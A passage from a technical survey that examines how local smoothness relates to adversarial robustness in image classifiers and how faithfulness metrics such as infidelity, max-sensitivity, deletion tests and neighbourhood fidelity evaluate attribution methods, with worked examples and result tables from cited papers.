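Because one of the two points is always the original image, this ratio can be smaller than the steepest slope in the region and still give a safe radius. In the running example with ε = 0.8, and class B's score fixed at 0, the largest ratio is 1.25, reached at x′ = 0.8. Dividing the margin of 1 by 1.25 gives 0.8, the exact minimum distortion, whereas the local Lipschitz constant of 5 gives only 0.2. However, the search can miss this maximum. The ratio is 1 everywhere between −0.8 and 0.5, so a search that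 starts there has no slope to follow and returns 1. Like CLEVER, the method can therefore underestimate the largest ratio, and gradient masking can make a network look smoother than it is.

Yang and colleagues compared six kinds of training:

- ordinary training;
- gradient regularisation, which penalises the squared length of the loss gradient;
- locally linear regularisation, which penalises the gap between the loss near an image and its linear approximation;
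- adversarial training with PGD;
- robust self-training, which adds the loss on attacked images, with weight λ, to the ordinary loss;
- TRADES, which adds, with weight β, the largest change in the network's output that an allowed perturbation can cause.

The table shows the results on test images, with a ten-step PGD attack at the ε given above. "Constant" is the empirical Lipschitz constant, and the accuracies are percentages.

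| Training | CIFAR-10: constant | Clean | Attacked | Restricted ImageNet: constant | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 93.8 | 0.0 | 32,229 | 93.5 | 7.9 |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 80.7 | 21.3 | 887 | 88.5 | 62.1 |
| Locally linear | 94.7 | 91.4 | 22.1 | 4,796 | 93.4 | 52.6 |
| Robust self-training, λ = 2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 41.8 | 394 | 91.1 | 81.4 |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 83.5 | 43.5 | 288 | 90.3 | 82.3 |
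| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 85.0 | 43.7 | 2,145 | 92.3 | 79.9 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.4 | 85.6 | 46.6 | 397 | 90.8 | 82.3 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 201 | 88.9 | 82.1 |

The robust networks are all much smoother than the ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues describe local smoothness as "mostly correlated" with accuracy under attack, with diminishing returns. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 3 to 6 halved the constant but left accuracy under attack almost unchanged and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. On MNIST with a small network, the same increase reduced the constant from 7.8 to 2.9 and accuracy under attack from 96.7% to 93.7%. A larger MNIST network did slightly better with β = 6 than with β = 3, so the small one may have lacked the capacity to be both smooth and accurate.

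Smoothness is a poor guide to which robustly trained network best resists attack. Across all ten networks in the full CIFAR-10 results, which include two more settings of λ, the rank correlation between smoothness and accuracy under attack is 0.69. Among the seven that use adversarial training, robust self-training or TRADES, it is only 0.11. The same seven methods give 0.39 on Restricted ImageNet. Seven networks, each trained once, are too few for a precise estimate, but most of the overall correlation comes from the contrast between robust and non-robust training. Another NeurIPS reviewer raised the same objection, noting that on Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 was less smooth than gradient regularisation but far more robust.

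A stronger attack, which targets each wrong class in turn, typically lowered accuracy by one to five points but did not change the general pattern. On CIFAR-10, however, accuracy with locally linear regularisation fell from 22.1% to 14.6%, below the 19.2% with gradient regularisation.

### Why a small constant is not enough

On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 produced almost equal constants, 28.5 and 28.0, but accuracy under attack was twice as high with TRADES, possibly because the constant, like the Jacobian norm, depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing every score of the TRADES network by ten would lower its constant to 2.8 without changing any prediction, so the constant is meaningful only relative to the margin. Yang and colleagues' theorem fixes the scale by requiring a margin of at least 2, but their tables do not include margins, so we cannot tell how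 much of a low constant is due to a flatter decision function and how much to smaller scores.

A network's Lipschitz constant also depends on whether one measures raw scores or probabilities. Luo and colleagues prove that the softmax function has a Lipschitz constant of exactly ½ in the l2 norm, where some earlier work had given 1. Converting scores to probabilities therefore at least halves the network's constant, again without changing any prediction.

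The location of a steep slope matters as much as its size. Consider two classifiers with the margins

1 − 100 max(0, x − 0.1) and 1 − 100 max(0, x − 0.79).

At x = 0, both classifiers have a margin of 1 and a slope of zero, and over the region from −1 to 1 both have a Lipschitz constant of 100. But the first changes its prediction at 0.11 and the second at 0.80. Neither a measurement at the point itself, such as the Jacobian norm, nor the Lipschitz constant for the whole region can distinguish them. The Lipschitz constant within a radius of 0.5 distinguishes them because it is 100 for the first and 0 for the second.

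*Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) gives an extreme example of this, a classifier that jumps from one class to the other exactly halfway between two training points. Its output is constant around each point, up to half the distance between them, so it is as robust as possible on those points. Yet it has no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole space. A large constant therefore doesn't prove that a classifier is vulnerable, and a small one proves robustness only if the margin is large enough.

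### The generalisation gap

Yang and colleagues point to the gap between training and test performance to explain why training does not find a smooth and accurate classifier, even if one exists. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified about 93% of its training images correctly under attack but only 44% of the test images. The ordinary network had no such gap because it failed under attack on both sets. Smoothness near the training images does not seem to carry over reliably to new ones.

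Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. TRADES benefited most:

| TRADES network | Dropout | Constant | Clean | Attacked | Training–test gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, β = 3 | No | 10.2 | 91.9% | 54.4% | 33.3 points |
| SVHN, β = 3 | Yes | 5.0 | 94.1% | 62.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, β = 6 | No | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 42.7 points |
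| CIFAR-10, β = 6 | Yes | 8.1 | 84.7% | 52.3% | 26.5 points |

Dropout did not always help. On CIFAR-10, it improved the clean accuracy of networks trained with adversarial training and robust self-training, but made them less smooth and slightly less robust. The best CIFAR-10 result, 52.3%, was far below the near-perfect accuracy that the separation argument allows. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the problem to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

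### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that the data can create a conflict between robustness and accuracy. They constructed a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One feature equals y with probability p, say 95%. Each of d further features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. With η = 3/√d and large d, each of these further features alone barely predicts the class, but the sign of their average is right more than 99% of the time.

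An attacker who can change each feature by 2η can make all the weak features look as if they came from the other class. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, so a change of 0.06 per feature is enough. A classifier that averages them is then wrong more than 99% of the time, while one that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

No classifier can escape this conflict. An attacked input whose strong feature is correct looks exactly like an unaltered input of the other class whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier must treat the two alike, but the first kind makes up 95% of attacked inputs and the second only 5% of unaltered ones. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an error rate of at most δ on unaltered inputs has an accuracy under attack of at most

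δp/(1 − p).

For p = 0.95 this bound is 19δ, so 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% accuracy under attack, and 96% allows at most 76%. More training data cannot raise these limits. In experiments on real images, adversarial training could improve clean accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it with the full datasets.

Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this distribution are not separated, because normal distributions overlap, and that the theorem applies only to attacks of size at least 2η. Since the classes in real datasets are separated by much more than the usual attack size, they conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

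A finite sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would also pass the separation test, which weakens the reply. With 10,000 weak features and 50,000 examples, the closest pair would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some feature, which is 50 times the attack size. One could build a perfectly robust classifier for those 50,000 examples, but the theorem rules out one that is both robust and highly accurate on new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements alone do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness over the whole distribution, and they infer it only by assuming that the datasets represent the full range of possible images. Their results refute the claim that the benchmark images themselves force a trade-off, but leave open whether a network can learn to avoid it.

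A third explanation is that training with perturbed examples can reduce accuracy even when a perfect classifier exists. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy*, analysed linear regression in a setting where the best linear predictor has no error with or without perturbations. With limited data, adding correctly labelled perturbed examples can still increase the error on unaltered inputs. Their remedy is robust self-training, which in its original form also uses unlabelled data. Yang and colleagues left such data out of their comparison. Raghunathan and colleagues report that robust self-training improved both kinds of accuracy on CIFAR-10 when combined with different forms of adversarial training. This supports the view that at least part of the trade-off comes from a shortage of data.

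### Robust accuracy and smoothness in recent work

Robust accuracy has risen considerably since 2020. *VanillaBench*, which compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones in July 2026, lists these models as the most robust. Their robustness was measured with AutoAttack, a stronger attack than the ten-step PGD used in the 2020 study.

| Benchmark | l-infinity limit | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model |
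|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The chart captions in *VanillaBench* give a maximum of 64% for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which conflicts with its text. All three models use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. RobustBench contained no model newer than 2024, so newer models may exceed these figures.

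Robust models are still less accurate on clean data than ordinary ones, but the gap has shrunk. The average clean accuracy of new robust models on ImageNet rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture, robust models lose an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The progress is consistent with the claim that the methods of 2020 were far from any fundamental limit, but it does not settle whether a limit exists.

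Recent evidence on smoothness itself is more limited. Xu and Sivaranjani used their guaranteed Lipschitz bounds, rather than a search, to compare two MNIST networks with the same architecture, one trained normally and one with a Jacobian penalty, at eight l2 radii from 1/256 to 1/2. At every radius, the penalised network had both a lower average bound and a lower failure rate under PGD, but two networks are too few to establish a correlation. The bounds also came from 20 sampled images and the failure rates from the whole test set, so the experiment cannot show whether the images with the highest bounds were the ones on which the attack succeeded.

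*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) found that the benefit of local smoothness can depend on the size of the attack. A prototype classifier compares an image's internal representation with learned examples of each class, and the paper trains the network that produces this representation to be locally smooth. On MNIST, this raised the average l2 distortion needed to change a prediction from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the smoother classifiers did better against small perturbations, but their lead shrank as the perturbations grew. An unconstrained prototype classifier eventually overtook them on Imagenette, and on CIFAR-10 under the fast gradient sign method. Limiting slopes close to an image may not help against an attack that moves well outside that region.

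Smoothness may also have a drawback in ensembles of networks. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) accepts that a lower Lipschitz constant makes each network harder to attack, but conjectures that it also makes the networks' decision boundaries more alike. An adversarial example that fools one network would then be more likely to fool the others.

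## Infidelity and max-sensitivity: scoring an attribution by the changes it predicts

An attribution makes testable predictions about how a classifier's output will change when its input changes. If a feature's attribution score is 2, for example, lowering that feature by 0.1 should lower the output by about 0.2. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to define infidelity, which measures how far the predicted changes are from the actual ones. The paper also defines max-sensitivity, which measures how much the attribution itself changes when the input changes slightly.

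### Predicted and actual changes

Let φ be the attribution for an input x, and let I be a random change that is subtracted from x. Then

INFD(φ) = E[ ( I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ],

where E is the average over the random changes. I·φ is the drop in the score that the attribution predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. Lower values are better.

The definition doesn't specify the distribution of I. Yeh and colleagues wanted changes large enough to matter rather than infinitesimal ones. Their options include replacing the whole input with a baseline such as a black image, replacing random subsets of features, and adding noise to the baseline so that the result depends less on one arbitrary baseline. For photographs, they removed square patches, because removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain.

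Once the distribution is fixed, finding the best attribution is a linear regression without an intercept. The random changes are the inputs and the actual drops are the targets. Setting the derivative of the infidelity to zero gives

E[I Iᵀ] φ = E[ I (f(x) − f(x − I)) ],

and therefore

φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[ I (f(x) − f(x − I)) ].

The inverse exists only if the changes vary in every direction. With a single fixed change, there is one equation for d unknowns, so many attributions have zero infidelity. They need only satisfy completeness, which means that each attribution's predicted contributions add up to the actual drop.

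Yeh and colleagues also write the solution in terms of Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input. The dot product of I with this average equals the actual drop. The best attribution is therefore a weighted average of Integrated Gradients over many baselines, much as SmoothGrad averages ordinary gradients.

In the running example at x = 0, the formula reduces to the average of I times the drop, divided by the average of I². For changes spread uniformly between −1 and 1, this is (1/48)/(1/3) = 0.0625. The result depends strongly on the range:

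| Range of changes | Infidelity of the gradient (slope 1) | Infidelity of slope 0 | Best slope | Its infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 0 | 0.083 | 1 | 0 |
| ±0.8 | 0.203 | 0.180 | 0.446 | 0.137 |
| ±1 | 0.75 | 0.458 | 0.0625 | 0.457 |
| ±2 | 10.1 | 6.40 | −0.90 | 5.32 |

The gradient is exact up to the bend at 0.5. On the range ±0.8, it does worse than an attribution of zero, which would mean that x has no effect. On ±1, even the best slope barely improves on zero, because no single slope can describe a margin that rises and then falls steeply. Someone who saw only the value 0.0625 might conclude that x hardly matters, although raising x by 0.8 changes the predicted class.

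### Each method is best under its own perturbations

Many existing attributions minimise infidelity for a particular choice of I. Very small changes to one feature at a time give the gradient. Setting one feature at a time to zero gives the occlusion score, which is the resulting drop in the classifier's output. Removing random subsets of features, weighted as in the SHAP regression, gives the Shapley values.

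Yeh and colleagues present this as unifying the field, but it also weakens infidelity as a neutral test. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) objects that a perturbation-based metric may simply favour whichever explainer minimises it. The choice of neighbourhood and error measure can make LIME, the gradient or SHAP score best. When Yeh and colleagues computed infidelity with SHAP's own perturbations, SHAP had the lowest score. A low infidelity is therefore informative only if there is an independent reason to care about the perturbations used to compute it.

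### How much the attribution itself changes

If Φ(x) is the attribution that a method produces for input x, its max-sensitivity within a radius r is

max over ‖y − x‖ ≤ r of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖.

An earlier measure, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divides by the distance between the inputs:

max over y near x of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖₂ / ‖y − x‖₂.

This is a local Lipschitz constant for the explanation, with x fixed as one of the two points. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the maximum with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each trial point and needs no gradients. They allowed 200 trials per input, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP. Because tiny changes make no sense for categorical data, they also defined a version that compares only real test inputs. For one input from the Boston housing data, the first version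 gave 18.17 for LIME and 6.98 for SHAP. With the second version on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal-risk records, SHAP had the higher maximum, at 3.63 compared with 0.67 for LIME.

Yeh and colleagues dropped the division because the ratio can be infinite when the explanation is the gradient of a ReLU network. In the running example, the gradient jumps from 1 to −5 at x = 0.5. For an input at 0.49, with r = 0.1, the max-sensitivity is 6 and the ratio is 600. At 0.499, the max-sensitivity is still 6, but the ratio is 6,000.

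Max-sensitivity is also easier to estimate from random samples, although the samples can miss the largest change, as they can with CLEVER. Yeh and colleagues used only 50 random points per image.

An explanation that is the same for every input has a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, but may contain no information about the classifier. A correct explanation can also be very sensitive. In the running example, the gradient is correct on both sides of the bend, and its jump reflects a real change in the classifier. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want to see its unstable behaviour, while someone studying the phenomenon behind the data needs an explanation that leaves that behaviour out.

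### When smoothing improves both scores

Smoothing averages the attributions for points z near the input, with weights k(x, z):

Φ_k(x) = ∫ Φ(z) k(x, z) dz.

With Gaussian weights and gradients, this is SmoothGrad. Yeh and colleagues prove that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed attribution is at most the weighted average of the original max-sensitivities at the nearby points. Their result for infidelity is less obvious:

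INFD(Φ_k, x) ≤ C₂/(1 − 2√C₁) × ∫ INFD(Φ, z) k(x, z) dz.

Each constant is the largest value, over all inputs x, of a ratio with denominator D, the mean squared error from using the attributions at the nearby points to predict the classifier's changes at x. The numerator of C₁ is the mean squared difference between the classifier's changes at those points and its changes at x. C₁ is small when the classifier's response varies much less from point to point than the attributions do. The numerator of C₂ is the error that remains after averaging the attributions. C₂ is never more than 1, and it is small when errors at different points cancel.

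The published theorem's condition, C₁ ≤ 1/√2 (about 0.71), is too weak. The proof divides by 1 − 2√C₁, which is positive only if C₁ is below 1/4. At C₁ = 0.5 the bound would be negative, which is impossible for a mean squared error. Even when C₁ is below 1/4, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. With C₁ = 0.04, for example, C₂ must be below 0.6.

The improvement is also relative to the average infidelity at nearby points, not to the infidelity at x itself. Yeh and colleagues say that the two are usually very close. In the running example at x = 0 they can differ, and smoothing can help or harm depending on the range of changes:

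| Standard deviation of the smoothing noise | Smoothed slope | Infidelity on ±1 | Infidelity on ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.076 |
| 1 | −0.85 | 0.74 | 0.286 |

On ±1, moderate smoothing brings the slope close to the best value, and stronger smoothing overshoots it. Yeh and colleagues saw the same pattern on MNIST. As they widened the smoothing, infidelity fell and then rose, while max-sensitivity kept falling. On ±0.5, the gradient is already exact, so any smoothing makes the explanation worse.

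### The experiments

Yeh and colleagues tested attributions on 50 images per dataset. The table gives their results for attributions multiplied by the input, with infidelity computed by removing square patches. The last row shows the attribution that minimises this version of infidelity.

| Attribution | MNIST: max-sensitivity | Infidelity | CIFAR-10: max-sensitivity | Infidelity | ImageNet: max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
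|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.56 | 2.38 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.28 | 1.89 | 1.15 | 13.94 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 1.88 | 1.08 | 16.03 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 0.26 | 1.72 | 0.90 | 15.90 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 1.20 | 0.93 | 5.78 | – | – |
| Least-squares optimum | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 2.27 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

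Smoothing roughly halved max-sensitivity on MNIST and ImageNet but changed infidelity much less, by only 4% on ImageNet. Smoothing the gradient reduced infidelity more, from 4.12 to 1.84, in a separate MNIST test that used noisy baselines instead of patches and did not multiply by the input.

The least-squares optimum necessarily had the lowest infidelity everywhere, but on ImageNet it was also the least stable. Yeh and colleagues scaled every attribution to length 1 before measuring sensitivity, so a sensitivity of 1 corresponds to a 60-degree change in the attribution's direction, and 1.33 to an 83-degree change.

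They also multiplied each attribution by the factor that minimised its infidelity. The scores therefore compare the relative importance of features, not the size of the predicted changes. In the running example, which has only one feature, this step would rescale the gradient from 1 to 0.0625 and give it the best possible score.

To see whether infidelity matches human judgement, Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures that showed a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the image and the other on the caption. Sixteen people looked at attributions and guessed which half each classifier used.

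| Attribution | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Least-squares optimum | 0.00 | 88% |

The order matches, but the first three results are no better than chance, given two possible answers and 32 guesses per method. The optimum also had an advantage because its perturbations removed the left or right half of the picture, and participants had to choose between those same two halves.

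### Low infidelity does not mean low vulnerability

Both scores depend on how curved the classifier is. If its curvature in the region is at most L, Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient's max-sensitivity is at most Lr and its infidelity at most (L²/2) E[‖I‖⁴]. Neither limit depends on the slope. A classifier with margin 1 + 100x has no curvature, so its gradient scores zero on both measures over any range, even though lowering x from 0 to −0.01 reaches the decision boundary.

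Adversarial training can nevertheless improve both scores. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with the adversarially trained one from Mądry and colleagues. The gradient's infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36, and its max-sensitivity from 2.32 to 0.21. SHAP's infidelity fell from 1.20 to 0.14.

Part of this improvement may come from scale. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by 10 divides infidelity by 100 without changing any prediction, and adversarially trained networks tend to have flatter scores. This comparison also apparently used a different scaling from the main experiment, because attributions of length 1 are at most 2 apart and the max-sensitivity here is 2.32.

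The theoretical explanation also has a gap. Yeh and colleagues prove that the loss under attack is at most the ordinary loss plus penalties on slope and curvature. They conclude that adversarial training in effect reduces those penalties, but lowering the loss under attack does not necessarily lower its upper bound.

### Relative stability

Raw differences between attributions are hard to compare across methods whose numbers have different ranges. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) therefore uses the percentage change in the attribution and divides it by the change in something else:

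max over x′ near x with the same prediction of ‖(Φ(x) − Φ(x′)) / Φ(x)‖ / D(x, x′).

D is the change in the input for relative input stability, in an internal layer of the network for relative representation stability, and in the raw scores for relative output stability. A small constant prevents division by zero. As Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) explain in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, these measures were introduced because the earlier Lipschitz measure assumes that a model behaves similarly on nearby inputs. Dividing by the internal change allows for models that do not.

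In the running example, relative output stability gives the gradient a very poor score when comparing x = 0 with x = 0.6, even though the gradient is correct at both points. Between them, the margin rises from 1 and falls back to 1, while the gradient changes from 1 to −5. The output change is therefore zero, and only the small constant in the denominator keeps the ratio finite.

Definitions also vary between studies. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), which evaluates explanations of a network that recognises human activities, describes the output version using predicted probabilities instead of raw scores. Probabilities hardly change when a network is very confident, so the same explanation could look much less stable under this definition.

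LIME and SHAP often rely on random sampling, so their scores can also vary when the input stays the same. Conti and colleagues ran each method 50 times on the same inputs and measured how much the distributions of feature scores overlapped. They then counted how many of the top-ranked features were clearly separated from one another. With random forests on two of four datasets, SHAP's count was higher than LIME's for every input. This shows only that SHAP's rankings were more repeatable, and they could still be wrong.

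### Deletion tests

Many faithfulness tests use an attribution only as a ranking of features. A deletion test removes the features in order of importance, usually by replacing them with a baseline value, and records how far the score s of the predicted class drops. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, averages the drops over L steps:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ from k = 0 to L of [ s(x) − s(x without its top k features) ].

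An insertion test starts from an uninformative input, such as a blurred image, and restores the most important features first. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) points out that researchers have reinvented these tests several times under different names. It also describes infidelity as related to μ-Fidelity, which removes random subsets of features and measures the correlation between their total attribution and the drop in the score. Infidelity uses squared error instead of correlation.

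The main objection to these tests is that a sentence with missing words, or a photograph with grey patches, is unlike anything in the training data. The score may drop because the model has lost important information or because the input is strange. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) suggests that deletion and insertion scores can be severely misleading for this reason.

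*Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) found direct evidence of the problem in text classifiers. One classifier gave a phrase from a favourable film review a 99.1% probability of being positive. Masking the three most important words lowered this to 71.7%, but masking two more raised it to 94.8%. Across four datasets, masking also moved the classifiers' internal representations away from those of ordinary text.

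Crothers and colleagues then compared two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, which detected toxic Wikipedia comments about equally well. They scored faithfulness higher when masking fewer words was enough to change the prediction, and an input added nothing to the score if its prediction never changed.

| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Classification performance (F1) | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| Faithfulness score | 30.4 | 11.8 |
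| Inputs whose prediction never changed | 9% | 86% |

About 91% of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment is very unlikely to make it toxic, so RoBERTa's unchanged predictions were usually correct. Masking the most important words until the prediction changes also closely resembles an adversarial attack, so the test can penalise a model for being robust. Crothers and colleagues conclude that researchers can use such scores to compare explanations of one model, but not to compare the interpretability of different models.

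In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) tried to limit the effect of unfamiliar inputs when evaluating explanations of models that read documents. They replaced between 10% and 80% of the features at random with different baselines and chose the baseline that reduced the model's performance least. They reasoned that every baseline removes information, so any extra drop in performance probably comes from unfamiliar inputs. However, a baseline might also cause only a small drop because it leaves some information in place.

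### Do faithfulness scores agree?

*DocXEval* is one of the largest recent comparisons, with 13 attribution methods, 17 metrics, four models and eight datasets. AOPC and several other scores based on removing features ranked the methods in similar orders. Infidelity, computed with noisy baselines, was almost identical for every method except two based on attention weights, and statistical tests could hardly distinguish the methods. Saifullah and colleagues judged both infidelity and monotonicity unsuitable for their setting. Monotonicity is a yes-or-no test, and explanations failed it most of the time because even slight noise can cause a failure.

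The running example suggests one way that infidelity can fail to distinguish between attributions. On the range ±1, the infidelity of a zero slope is only 0.001 higher than that of the best possible slope, because most of the error comes from a bend that no slope can capture. Saifullah and colleagues did not test whether this happened in their models.

The other scores may be wrong even where they agree. Occlusion, which removes groups of neighbouring features, scored as the most faithful method overall. The deletion metrics may have favoured it, because they also remove features and used the same baselines and feature groups as the attributions.

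Another way to test a metric is to damage an explanation and see whether its score gets worse. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) tested six metrics this way. Infidelity did not penalise explanations with shuffled values, and measures of complexity and sparseness rated damaged explanations above intact ones.

Selbæk and Hammer propose adding up the effects an explanation gives for each feature and checking how well the total reproduces the model's predictions on new data. On 13 real datasets, this score was 0.80 for SHAP and 0.54 for LIME, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Shuffling the values reduced both scores below zero. The test detects damage well, but it measures only effects that add up across features and misses interactions between them.

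In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue that faithfulness scores often disagree because they test different claims. They describe each score by the inputs it compares with x, the model response it counts as favourable, and how it combines the results. Infidelity compares x with randomly changed copies of it, rewards output changes close to those the attribution predicts, and averages the results. Comprehensiveness deletes the most important features and rewards a large drop in the model's score, while sufficiency keeps only those features and rewards a small drop.

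They show with a small example that these three scores can reverse each other's rankings. The input has four features and a score of 20. Removing each feature alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three attributions, with the two highest-ranked features counted as important:

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
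|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one score. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but keeping only its top two features leaves a score of 1, because the features interact. The example shows that the scores can disagree, but not how often they do in practice.

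Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of an explanation should determine which claim to test. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the main reasons for the rejection. Suppose that a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the predicted log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the figure for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

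Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. If a penalty applies whenever at least one of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Both factors would score zero, even though together they account for the whole penalty.

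## Neighbourhood fidelity: how well a simple local model fits around an input

Add a constant to an attribution and it becomes a small linear model, which predicts the classifier's output at any point near the input. Neighbourhood fidelity is the average error of those predictions. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, define it as

NF = E over x′ ~ N_x of [ (e(x′) − f(x′))² ],

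where f is the original model, e is the local model and N_x is a distribution of points around x, usually Gaussian noise. Despite the name, lower values are better. Infidelity compares changes from the classifier's output at x, so it never penalises a local model for missing that output. Neighbourhood fidelity does.

In the running example, the best straight line for the interval from −1 to 1 is 0.625 + 0.0625x, and its neighbourhood fidelity is 0.316. At x = 0 the line gives a margin of 0.625, although the true margin is 1.

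### Steep functions can be easy to explain

As with infidelity, a function does not have to be flat to score well. Plumb and colleagues point out that a linear model with large coefficients has a large Lipschitz constant but an almost perfect linear explanation. For example, adding 100x to the margin of the running example adds 100 to the slope of the best line but leaves the neighbourhood fidelity at 0.316. The steepest slope of the margin rises from 5 to 101, and the minimum adversarial distortion at x = 0 falls from 0.8 to 0.0099.

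The difference between a function and its local model determines how hard the function is to explain. If this difference varies strongly, the explanation is poor, however flat or steep the function is.

Low local sensitivity still guarantees that a simple local model fits well. If the Lipschitz constant in the neighbourhood is L, the output at x′ differs from the output at x by at most L‖x′ − x‖. A local model that always predicts f(x) therefore has a mean squared error of at most L² E[‖x′ − x‖²], and the best linear model does at least as well. However, a small error does not limit the slope, so neighbourhood fidelity cannot establish a safe radius.

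Common ways of smoothing a network may not make it easier to explain. Plumb and colleagues tried l1 and l2 penalties on the weights and found little effect. On a housing dataset, LIME's neighbourhood fidelity was 0.14 without a penalty, 0.13 with the l1 penalty and 0.12 with the l2 penalty.

### Training a network to be explainable

Plumb and colleagues instead penalise poor fidelity directly. Their method, ExpO, adds four steps to the calculation of the training loss:

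1. Sample m points around a training input.
2. Compute the network's output at each point.
3. Fit a linear model to these outputs by least squares.
4. Multiply the mean squared error of the fit by a weight γ and add it to the loss.

The network can reduce this penalty on the local linear model's error by becoming more linear near its training inputs, without becoming flatter. The number of sampled points must exceed the number of features, since otherwise a linear model can fit the points exactly. A version that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

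The ExpO penalty was tested on seven regression datasets, with 392 to 515,345 examples each and targets scaled to a variance of 1, and on one medical classification task. The table compares models trained with and without the penalty on six of the datasets, using LIME's explanations of test inputs. Stability is the mean squared change in the explanation between an input and its neighbours, and lower is better.

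| Dataset | Prediction error | Neighbourhood fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.041 → 0.011 | 0.0011 → 0.0001 |
| Communities | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| Housing | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 | 0.0047 → 0.0012 |
| Music | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.112 → 0.066 | 0.0110 → 0.0023 |
| Red wine | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.0025 | 0.0013 → 0.00007 |
| Song release years | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 | 0.0368 → 0.0017 |

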